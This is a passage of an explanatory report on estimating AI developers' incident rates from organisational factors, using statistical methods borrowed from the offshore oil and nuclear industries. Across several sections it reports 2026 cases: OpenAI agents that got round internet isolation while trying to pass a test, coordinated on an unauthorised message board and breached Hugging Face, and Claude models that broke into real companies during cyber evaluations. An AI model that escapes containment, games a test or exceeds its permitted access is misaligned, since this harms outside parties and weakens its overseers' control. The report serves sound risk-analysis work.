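# Estimating how often an AI developer will have an incident, from organisational factors and without failure statistics

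## Why AI developers have no incident rates to start from

Risk analysts in offshore oil, nuclear power and the chemical industry estimate how often a given organisation will have a given kind of accident. They usually start with the industry average, then raise or lower it according to factors such as how rushed the organisation's staff are, how well they pass on information and who checks their work. Such estimates would also be useful for AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. An agent is an AI system that plans and then acts with little human supervision, for instance by running code or using websites. But nobody has an industry average for AI developers, so analysts have no figure to adjust.

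An insurer, a regulator or a developer's own board might ask how many times the developer's AI systems will break into an outside party's computers next year. The law firm Stewarts' article *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) describes one such break-in, in which agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Insurers currently have no incident rates for AI developers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, they often underwrite AI policies using simulated tests of how likely a system is to make errors, and the reinsurer Munich Re offers only up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, while specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens if not hundreds of billions. A simulated test measures errors under test conditions, but not how many times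 a year the developer's staff will run the system with a live internet connection or how often they will set up the run wrongly.

### How an established industry gets its average

An industry's average incident rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for failure. For example, offshore leak rates are calculated by dividing the total number of leaks on a group of platforms by the total years those platforms operated, giving leaks per platform-year. An analyst assessing another platform can use that figure as a base rate, meaning the average frequency of the incident in a comparable population.

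Autonomous vehicle testing in California is one area of AI that already has counts of both incidents and exposure. The state requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year, with penalties for failing to do so. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting data as a rare benchmark, because anyone can divide the collisions by the miles. An incident rate is therefore possible in AI, and California has one because the law requires every company testing there to report both collisions and mileage under the same definitions.

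### What is missing for AI developers

The population of AI developers is tiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, reports that over 80% of deployments use models from three providers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial stake in the subject.) Following three firms for five years gives fifteen developer-years of data. An incident that happens on average once in thirty developer-years would probably not appear in that record.

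AI development also changes quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, or increases about eightfold in a year. Platform operation stays more or less the same over five years, but an average over five years of AI development would describe a mixture of systems, most of which the developer has since replaced.

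Developers have also had little obligation to report incidents. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. Eight of the nine safety-critical US industries they used for comparison, which included nuclear power, aviation and dams, had reporting systems that went beyond independent databases. Mandates will help, but under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems go to the authorities and not to the public.

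The legal thresholds are high as well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions, which differ widely. Suppose an agent gets into another company's server and that company's staff shut it out before it does any damage. The event qualifies for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue to which anyone can submit, because the database accepts near harms. It probably does not meet the definition used by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which requires actual harm. The EU's "serious incident" requires something like a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law, SB 53, covers loss of control of a model when this causes death or bodily injury, and some cases where a model deceives its own developer outside an evaluation. A harmless break-in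 during a test would most likely fall outside both laws. New York has since adopted California's definition.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The answer strongly affects the incident rate, but there is no common rule. Recording near misses would supply more events to count, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, while public databases lack activity logs and system details. But internal logs have gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Each developer's log also covers only that developer, so calculating an average across developers would require several of them to pool their records.

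The data for the denominator are worse. Trout and colleagues had to assemble a measure of AI usage from monthly and weekly users, daily messages, tokens processed (the fragments of text that models read and write) and business spending on access to models. None of these counts the agent runs in which a break-in could occur. A developer might double its customers without running any more risky evaluations, or do the reverse.

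### What the public databases hold

AI developers have catalogues of incidents instead of incident rates. Contributors submit incidents to the AI Incident Database with supporting sources, mostly news articles, and editors review them. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) drew on 1,256 incidents from the database up to November 2025, supported by 6,163 news items. For the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, software gathers clusters of news articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard (an event that might have led to harm) or irrelevant. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the monitor contains 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

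These totals depend heavily on how the records are sorted. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined both catalogues with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, in September 2026. They checked each OECD record for whether harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed, and merged the duplicates. Of their 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor, a third fewer than the monitor's own earlier total. Part of the drop comes from merging records that another catalogue already held, and part from a stricter definition of "incident".

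Allmendinger and colleagues also linked incidents to 328 companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. This makes it possible to count incidents per company, but the counts would be a poor guide to which company is riskier. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so the catalogues depend mainly on outsiders who notice and publish, and outsiders notice famous companies more. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, acknowledges that its counts depend on who publishes, that its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and that vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes look worse because of them. It also records each event once, whether there was one victim or thousands.

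The underlying trouble is easy to write down. The number of incidents in a catalogue is roughly

recorded count = frequency × exposure × share that gets reported

and Abraham and colleagues name these same three factors as the ones that raw counts confound. If a catalogue's total doubles, any of the three may have doubled. With the second and third unknown, nobody can recover the first.

California requires companies to report autonomous-vehicle collisions, which makes it possible to check how well press-based counts track them. One comparison set the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports, against the monthly number of collisions reported to the state from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two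 series was only 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months either way did not produce a statistically significant match. Some of the mismatch may come from a difference in scope, since the press-based series included a few incidents outside California and others involving Tesla cars under human supervision. Even so, an analyst with only the press-based series would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

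The same study shows why a denominator matters: the number of incidents can stay flat while the rate falls. Over the four years with mileage data, the count of press-reported incidents was flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles drifted downwards. That decline was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Trout and colleagues attempted something similar for frontier AI as a whole. Their incident index averages press-reported incidents, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, each relative to its 2023 level. By 2025 the index had risen to 3.8 times its starting value and their usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. They still found a fall with nearly every combination of sources they tried leaving out. But the index counts attempts that a company blocked as well as actual harms, and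 a company that searches harder for abuse will report more of it. They rightly disclaim any estimate of an absolute rate, because the index measures only change since 2023 and the rate in 2023 is unknown.

Forecasting the counts does not solve this problem. Abraham and colleagues fitted a standard time-series model to the autonomous-vehicle incidents, which predicts the next value from a weighted average of past values, giving recent months the most weight. The series had been in what they call rapid expansion in February 2025, and the model projected a return to a lower, steadier level, as had happened after earlier peaks. This is a usable forecast of how many such incidents will reach the database, which might help its editors or an agency planning for the number of reports its staff must read, but it does not predict collisions per mile, let alone collisions at one company. A growth curve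 fitted to a whole catalogue's yearly totals has the same limit, even if it predicts next year's total exactly.

An incident catalogue can give a lower bound on the number of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that, because so many harms go unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents is likely to be a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. For a single developer, the lower bound is more reliable if the analyst reads each record and counts the confirmed incidents, such as two break-ins in a year. The records don't show how many more incidents there were, or how many opportunities there were for one to occur.

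### Frequency, probability and not knowing the rate

The insurer asked "how many times", and the answer is a frequency, the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, such as a developer-year. A frequency can be larger than one. It is easy to confuse with a probability, the chance of at least one incident in some period, which is often what people want instead.

To get from one to the other, cut the period into many short slices. If the frequency is λ and the period is t, the expected number of incidents is λt, and with n slices each slice has a chance of about λt/n of containing an incident. The chance that every slice is clear is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter. So

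probability of at least one incident = 1 − exp(−λt)

This assumes that the frequency stays constant over the period and that one incident does not change the chance of another. Both assumptions are doubtful for a developer that changes its systems every few months, or that might repeat one faulty set-up many times before anyone notices.

If a developer has an average of 0.5 break-ins a year (an invented figure), the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. This is less than 50% because some years have more than one break-in. The developer has a 61% chance of no break-ins that year, 30% of exactly one, 8% of two and a little over 1% of three or more. This spread is due to chance and would remain even if the analyst knew the frequency perfectly. Two equally careful developers can easily finish the year with none and two.

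Not knowing the true frequency also affects these chances. Suppose the analyst thinks frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one break-in drops to 34%, while the chance of three or more rises to about 3%, more than double the earlier figure. Reporting only the average hides these changes, and insurers care most about the bad years.

Estimates of how often nuclear reactors have serious incidents once differed fiftyfold. Trout and colleagues report that insurers put the rate at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the same period put it at 1 in 20,000. Over 1,000 reactor-years, the insurers' estimate implies two or three incidents, while the government's implies a 95% chance of none. Chance variation can't explain a gap that large, so at least one estimate of the rate was wrong. A later study found that the insurers'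 figure was of the right order of magnitude.

An insurer can spread chance variation over many policies, since one client's good year offsets another's bad one. But an error in the estimated incident frequency affects every policy priced from that estimate, and only evidence about the frequency can correct it.

For an AI developer, the analyst therefore begins by defining the incident and its exposure, and sets a starting frequency to stand in for the missing base rate. The analyst then adjusts that frequency for the state of the organisation, using scores for conditions such as time pressure and inspection. Finally, the analyst updates the result as incidents occur or don't occur, and tests the method against whatever record of its accuracy exists.

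## Defining the incident and counting the opportunities for it

To tell an insurer how many break-ins to expect next year, the analyst needs a definition of a break-in precise enough that two people who read the same records separately would arrive at the same count. They would need to agree, for example, on whether it is a break-in when an agent logs in to a stranger's account with a password that someone left on a public website, and whether an attack by hundreds of agents on one company counts as one break-in or many.

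An example from the offshore industry shows how much detail the definition of an incident can need. Vinnem and Røed (2012), in *OLF HC leak reduction project*, analysed oil and gas leaks on Norwegian installations from 2008 to 2011. They counted a leak if it came from the equipment that processes oil and gas and started at more than 0.1 kilograms a second, because smaller leaks are not thought capable of escalating. Leaks from pipelines and mobile drilling units did not count. Fifty-six leaks met the definition, and nine other events that the companies had reported did not. One of those nine injured someone, but the leak was too small to count. Where one company formally operated an installation and another provided the technical services, Vinnem and Røed counted the leak against the service provider.

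For the insurer's question, a comparable definition of an incident might be any case in which an AI system run by a developer, or by a contractor on its behalf, gains access to an outside party's computer or account without that party's permission. Cases that result from the same faulty set-up, or from the same batch of runs, would count as one incident.

OpenAI's July incident is a good test of this wording. Besides breaching Hugging Face, the agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed a week after its first announcement. All four count, even though the agents only read what was there in two of them, because the definition depends on permission and not on damage. The agents also used public text-sharing and screenshot services, but this does not count because they did not break into them.

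OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates an earlier event, an agent's first unintended access to the internet, to 26 May, during a training run. The agent had crossed a limit that OpenAI had set, but this access alone did not put it inside anyone else's system, so it is a near miss under the definition above. An analyst could write a second definition that covers it, such as "a system reaches the internet from an environment that should be closed", and keep a separate count. Every break-in from a closed environment includes at least one such event, so the second count will be at least as large as the number of those break-ins, and larger counts give steadier estimates. Adding the two counts would count some events twice.

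Severity also needs a stated threshold, and developers have so far used their own. After disclosing its first cases, Anthropic searched its records for further break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company found no additional cases beyond four, while SecurityWeek reported that it found none "of comparable or greater severity", which allows for any number of milder cases. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, but in the same update it mentioned a few accounts that its models had accessed during other evaluations. Those cases meet the definition above, but a count of headline incidents would omit them.

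### The incidents of 2026

The table below is based on the developers' own reports. Anthropic's cases all come from cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, in which the company had asked its Claude models to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

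| Developer and system | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Outside parties affected | Cause as the developer describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | From 9 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services | Agents got round the controls isolating them from the internet while trying to pass a test |
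| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 30 July | One company | Internet open by mistake; the fictional target shared its name with a real web address |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 30 July | One security company; harmful software ran on 15 systems in all | Internet open by mistake; the model took a real software registry for part of the simulation |
| Anthropic: internal research model | April or later | 30 July | One company | Internet open by mistake; the model looked elsewhere when it could not reach its target |
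| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | One third party | Internet access during a cyber evaluation |

These are immediate causes, and the organisational conditions behind them enter the estimate later, as scores.

The Mythos 5 case shows why the definition has to specify what counts as "access". Anthropic counts one breached organisation, because the model took that company's credentials and used them to get further in. But the model's software also ran on other people's machines without their permission. A strict reader could count the owners of all 15 systems as affected. An insurer would want to know in advance which reading the policy uses.

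The analyst must also decide whom to count an incident against. A rule like the Norwegian one might assign Anthropic's first three cases to Irregular. Meta and Google have also had cases in tests run by Irregular, so counting by developer spreads the cases over three companies, while counting by contractor assigns them all to one. An insurer that covers developers should count by developer but also record the contractor, since one contractor's mistake could lead to claims from several policyholders at once.

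### Choosing the unit

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July and OpenAI's of 21 July look very different depending on what the analyst counts.

| Unit | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, disclosed 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | 1 | 1 |
| Incidents, as the developer counts them | 1 | 3 |
| Organisations or accounts breached | 5 | 3 |
| Runs or agents that took part | about 700 | 6 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same number of disclosures, but Anthropic has three times as many incidents and OpenAI has over a hundred times as many runs or agents. Outside catalogues use their own units. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, covers all three of Anthropic's breaches in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

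A further drawback of counting agents is that the total can change without a new attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of 700 with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible. An analyst counting agents would have had to raise the total several hundredfold when the new figure came out.

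The agents were also far from independent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July, about 1,200 of which exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack. An agent's chance of attacking therefore depended mostly on whether others were already attacking. If each agent were counted as an incident, the formula that converts a frequency into a probability would give a meaningless result, because it assumes that incidents are independent. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case has the same problem on a smaller scale, since four runs of one faulty evaluation breached the same company.

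Counting the faulty set-up or batch as one incident avoids most of this. The analyst can then record the size of each incident separately, and calculate

expected organisations affected = frequency × average number affected per incident

The five incidents in the first table affected nine organisations or accounts, not counting the other owners of the 15 systems. The average is 1.8 per incident, but the Hugging Face incident accounts for five of the nine, and without it the average is 1. Five incidents are too few for a reliable average size, and an insurer should treat the size and frequency of incidents as separate uncertainties.

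### Choosing the exposure

To measure exposure, Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues (2007), in *Operational risk analysis*, a report on a Norwegian method for estimating leaks, start from the number of jobs that workers do:

frequency of an error = number of operations per year × probability of the error per operation

Replacing a gasket is an operation, for example, and fitting it wrongly is an error. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer's staff set up 300 closed test environments a year and leave the internet connection open in one of every hundred, making three errors a year. An error becomes an incident only if no barrier, such as a second person's check, catches it. If checks catch two of the three, one environment a year will go into use with its internet connection open.

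This formula separates the amount of work the developer does from how well it does that work. If the staff set up 600 environments next year and work just as carefully, the expected number of errors doubles, so a frequency per year would make the developer look twice as careless.

Incident records alone aren't enough to work out both how often staff make an error and how often checks miss it. Vinnem and Røed note that a leak from this kind of work happens only when someone makes an error and the check is either not done or fails to find it. Errors that a check caught aren't counted among the leaks, so dividing incidents by operations gives the chance that someone makes an error and nobody catches it. To learn how often staff make the error, a developer would also have to log the mistakes that its checks caught.

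The right measure of exposure is proportional to the expected number of incidents. For an internet connection that is open by mistake, this is the number of times an environment is set up, because one mistake affects every run in that environment. The number of evaluation runs fits better when the danger comes from what the model does in each run. Neither count would include the agent that reached the internet on 26 May, because it was in training. Training runs are few and vary enormously in size, so counting them gives only a crude measure. The number of releases suits incidents that begin when customers get a new model, but not accidents in tests months earlier.

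Agent-hours, the total time agents spend working, are a good measure of opportunity when long runs are riskier than short ones. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort were the main drivers of the July incident. Counting each run as one opportunity would give a brief attempt the same weight as one that lasts for days.

The difficulty of the task also matters. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the breach, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. This doesn't mean it was 47 times as likely to cause a breach, but it is a strong reason to count runs on apparently impossible tasks separately. Otherwise, a developer that added a thousand easy runs would seem to have become safer.

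Anthropic's reports show that the estimated rate falls when the exposure includes runs with little or no opportunity for the incident. Its first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, or 2.1 per 100,000 runs. Counting the six runs involved instead gives 4.3 per 100,000. Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed, so an analyst who includes that incident must also add the batch to the exposure. Anthropic then widened the search to a deliberately broad set of about 481 million transcripts. Four incidents in that set is less than one per 100 million, about 1/2,500 of the first rate. The broad search was a sensible way to find incidents, but the number of transcripts it covered is useless as an exposure for evaluation break-ins.

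### A test with a known number of runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted 122 runs, each an opportunity for an incident, and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of them (8.2%). The number of runs is small, and if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15%.

This is nearly 2,000 times the share of runs that led to a breach in Anthropic's first search, but an unsanctioned action online is a broader event than a breach of an organisation. The test conditions also differed. As Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and was running it without its cyber safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity.

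AISI's figure is therefore the probability of an unsanctioned action when internet access is on and the classifiers are off. An analyst can use it only after estimating how often those conditions occur. Suppose a developer does 10,000 closed evaluation runs a year without classifiers, and internet access is on by mistake in one run in a thousand (both figures are invented). Ten runs a year would meet AISI's conditions, and 8.2% of those is about 0.8 runs a year with an unsanctioned action. Applying 8.2% to all 10,000 runs would overestimate the number at 820.

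Even the 0.8 figure depends on the developer's tasks and instructions resembling AISI's. Anthropic suggests that its models might have behaved differently if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

Ordinary customer use differs even more. Customers often give agents internet access on purpose, but few ask a model to break into something, and the classifiers are on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents. The 122 runs can't test that claim, because AISI ran them with the safeguards off.

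### How the choice of exposure changes a ranking

An analyst comparing developers will get different answers with different measures of exposure, and Vinnem and Røed show how large the differences can be. They ranked Norwegian installations by leaks per year, by leaks per thousand leak points (places where a leak could start), and by leaks per thousand work permits issued for jobs in the process area.

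| Installation | Leaks per year | Rank by year | Rank by leak points | Rank by work permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU | 1.0 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| BW | 0.75 | joint 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI | 0.75 | joint 2 | not in top ten | not in top ten |
| AJ | 0.5 | joint 7 | 1 | 5 |
| AØ | 0.25 | not listed | 7 | 1 |

Installation AU had the most leaks per year but ranked only ninth in leaks per leak point and eighth in leaks per work permit. Its figures imply that it had about seven times as many leak points as AJ and about thirteen times as many work permits as AØ, so much of its high count came from being large and busy. BW ranked second or joint second on every measure, so the case that something was wrong there does not depend on which measure of exposure is used.

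AØ ranks first by leaks per work permit, but it had only one leak, since it is missing from the list by year, which includes every installation with at least two. Its rate was 10.2 leaks per thousand permits, but a single leak is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 57. The estimated rate for a small AI developer with one incident and few evaluation runs would be similarly uncertain.

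Vinnem and Røed considered work permits a reasonable measure because 60–70% of leaks result from people working on the equipment. Permits are less suitable for leaks caused by corrosion or worn-out seals, which depend more on how much equipment there is. Vinnem and Røed also tried a combined measure that weights leak points and permits equally. The combined measure produces another ranking but is hard to use for a forecast, because its unit doesn't correspond to any actual job or piece of equipment.

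The ranking by year is still correct. AU had the most leaks, and an insurer setting an annual premium needs the expected number per year. But the rate per operation better reflects how carefully an organisation works, which is what organisational scores are supposed to capture. An analyst can get both figures by estimating the rate per operation and multiplying it by the number of operations planned for next year. An analyst who starts from a rate per year and raises it because the developer is busy may count the volume of work twice.

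### Incidents that come to light late

A count is also incomplete when incidents have happened but nobody has found or disclosed them. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. All four of its known break-ins had happened by then, but its public count was zero. It rose to three on 30 July and to four on 9 September.

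Most of the delay came before discovery. Anthropic had identified the first three incidents by 24 July and published them six days later, but the earliest had happened in April. The fourth happened in January and took at least seven months to become public. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face, however, detected the attack on its systems and disclosed it before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents.

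Warning signs can also stay unknown outside a company for weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had already seen an agent reach the internet in late May. An outside analyst counting breaches of OpenAI's own limits would have had no record of either event at the time.

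Reporting deadlines limit only the delay after a company learns of an incident, not the months before that. Sidhu and colleagues list deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, and generally 15 days in California. The European Commission's draft reporting template asks for the start date and the detection date separately, which would let analysts measure the delay between them.

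If the analyst knew how long incidents usually take to become public, correcting the count would be simple. The analyst would divide the past year into quarters and estimate what share of each quarter's incidents should be public by now. Suppose the shares are 90%, 75%, 50% and 10%, from the oldest quarter to the most recent (invented figures). The average is 56.25%, so three recorded incidents imply a frequency of 3 ÷ 0.5625, or about 5.3 a year instead of 3. This assumes that the developer's exposure was the same in every quarter; otherwise the analyst should weight each quarter's share by its number of runs or set-ups.

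Nobody knows those shares for AI developers. The recorded delays come only from incidents that surfaced, so they leave out the longest ones, including those for incidents that nobody will ever find. Anthropic's four delays also came from a single investigation, prompted by another company's announcement. If OpenAI had disclosed its breach in May, Anthropic might have found the January incident after four months. The delays depend partly on when the company decided to look, and a future developer with continuous monitoring could have much shorter ones.

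Incidents disclosed close together can also be mistaken for incidents that happened close together. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed four incidents between them in the last ten days of July, but some of these had happened months earlier. The analyst should therefore date each incident by when it happened, and record the day on which the count was made. Counts for recent months will be too low at first, because some incidents will not have been disclosed yet. Even the Norwegian figures needed later corrections. Vinnem and Røed included a few leaks from 2008–2010 that were missing from the official count, and left out some from 2011 after investigations put them below the cut-off.

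## Starting frequencies from few or no events and from other industries

The simplest starting frequency is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. This is unreliable when there have been only a few incidents, and it gives zero when there have been none. Suppose an insurer asks about something worse than a break-in, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital's computers, and four developers have each gone five years without causing such a shutdown (an invented record). The estimate would be zero, but the insurer would still charge for cover, because 20 developer-years without an incident don't show that one can't happen. The analyst can get a more sensible figure from the same record, or borrow a rate from an industry that has had more accidents.

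### What a clean record rules out

If the true frequency is λ incidents per developer-year, the chance of having none in T developer-years is exp(−λT). A high frequency makes a clean record unlikely, so the analyst can look for the frequency at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

exp(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

λ ≈ 3/T

With T = 20, this is 0.15 incidents a year. Statisticians call the formula the rule of three, and its result is a 95% upper bound. If the true frequency were above 0.15, the chance of four developers all going five years without an incident would be less than 5%.

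Doctors use the same rule with operations in place of years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have done a procedure more than 30 times without a disaster. The rule is only an approximation for a probability per operation, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls it very accurate for large numbers of trials. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and concludes that the chance of a typo on any one page is below 15%. The exact bound, from (1 − p)^20 = 0.05, is 13.9%. For a frequency per year, the rule needs no minimum number of years, because the only approximation is rounding 2.996 up to 3.

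### From an upper bound to an estimate

An insurer that used 0.15 as its expected frequency would price the policy for something close to the worst case. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, make the same criticism of the rule of three in hospitals, where managers also want to know the most likely risk.

For a central estimate, the analyst has to choose a prior distribution, which states how probable each possible frequency was before the record began. Combining the prior with the record produces a posterior distribution, whose average can serve as the starting frequency. Semkow (2023) studied zero counts in physics and health physics and found no acceptable way to avoid choosing a prior by using classical statistics.

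The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior for analysts who have no information to put into one. For a frequency, it is proportional to 1/√λ. This form leads to the same posterior whether the analyst works in incidents per year or in years per incident. After k incidents in T years, the average of the posterior is

(k + 0.5)/T

which for a clean record is 0.5/T. Over 20 developer-years this is 0.025 a year, or one incident every 40 years.

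Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, treats each developer-year as a trial that either contains an incident or does not. It assumes that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. After k incident-years in n years, the estimated probability for the next year is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

or 1/22, about 0.045, for the clean record. The effect is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an incident and one without.

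The 0.15 figure is the largest because it is an upper bound, while the other two are averages. The Jeffreys and Laplace estimates differ because they use different priors. Laplace's prior implies that, before seeing any data, the analyst thought an incident was as likely as not in any given year, which is hard to defend for a hospital shutdown. Jeffreys's prior puts far more weight on very low frequencies. With that prior, after 20 years without an incident, half of the posterior probability lies below 0.011 a year, although 5% lies above 0.096.

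Laplace's estimate also depends on how the analyst divides up the time. If the trials are five-year blocks, there are four of them, and the estimate is 1/6 per block, or 0.033 a year. If the trials are months, it is 0.050 a year. Jeffreys's estimate uses only the total time, so it is the better default for a frequency.

These differences shrink as incidents accumulate:

| Incidents in 20 developer-years | Incidents ÷ years | Jeffreys | Laplace | 95% upper bound |
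|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.091 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.53 |

After a single incident, the Jeffreys estimate triples. By five incidents it hardly matters which prior the analyst chose. (The Laplace column assumes that no two incidents fell in the same developer-year.)

For a clean record, Quigley and colleagues instead recommend 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error and gives 0.02 here. Semkow compared several priors and preferred one based on maximum entropy, which had the smallest bias. The difference between 0.02 and 0.025 is unimportant for a starting frequency that later steps will adjust.

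A more serious error is to estimate each type of incident separately and add the results. Suppose the analyst lists ten ways in which an AI system could shut down a hospital and finds no cases of any of them in 20 developer-years. The ten Jeffreys estimates add up to 0.25 incidents a year, instead of 0.025 for a single estimate, and the upper bounds add up to 1.5 instead of 0.15, although the record is the same. Quigley and colleagues warn that pessimism compounds in this way when people combine upper bounds. Central estimates can be inflated too, because the Jeffreys method adds half an incident to the count for each type. The analyst should estimate the total first and then divide it among the types.

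Zero-event estimates can also make a new safeguard look more effective than the evidence justifies. In a hospital example from Quigley and colleagues, staff had misplaced 2 of 500 feeding tubes, a risk of 0.004. The hospital then required a radiology consultant to check an X-ray, and staff placed the next 125 tubes without a known complication. Their formula gives a risk of 0.0032, which they interpret as a reduction. But even at the old risk, there was about a 61% chance that 125 tubes would have no complications, so the lack of complications is very weak evidence that the check worked. Similarly, a quarter without incidents is very weak evidence that a developer's new safeguard works.

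### Why 20 clean years may be worth much less

All these figures rest on the assumptions that the frequency was constant, the years were independent and someone would have noticed any incident. None of these assumptions holds for AI developers, but the analyst can estimate how much the figures change when each one is false.

Suppose the frequency has doubled every year as systems have become more capable and developers have run more of them. Last year's frequency was then half of this year's, and the year before's was a quarter. Five clean years at one developer therefore count as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 1.94, years at this year's frequency, and the four developers together have 7.75 such years instead of 20. The upper bound on this year's frequency rises from 0.15 to 0.39, and if the frequency doubles again, next year's bound is 0.77.

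Developers' records are not independent when they share a contractor such as Irregular, a tool or a way of working. If one careful contractor prevented incidents at all four developers, their record is closer to five independent years than to 20, and the upper bound is 0.6.

Detection was clearly incomplete in 2026, since some of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months. If only half of all incidents are detected, the chance of recording none is exp(−0.5λT), and the bound doubles to 0.30. If the frequency is also doubling, the 20 developer-years are equivalent to fewer than four.

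An organisation can also have a clean record because it has raised its threshold for what counts as a failure. Richard Feynman described this at NASA in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written after the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Aviation regulators treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. About two-thirds of the Shuttle's blade sets that ran past a certain time in tests had cracks, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. The Shuttle's booster seals had also eroded on earlier flights. The designers had not expected any erosion, so it was evidence that the seals were unsafe, but NASA officials took those flights as evidence of safety because none had ended in disaster.

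The matching case at an AI developer is a near miss, such as the agent that reached the internet at OpenAI in May 2026. An analyst who applied the rule of three to a count of zero break-ins would have ignored that near miss, which was the most useful evidence available. It is better to estimate separately how often agents escape and how likely an escaped agent is to break into something.

### Borrowing a rate

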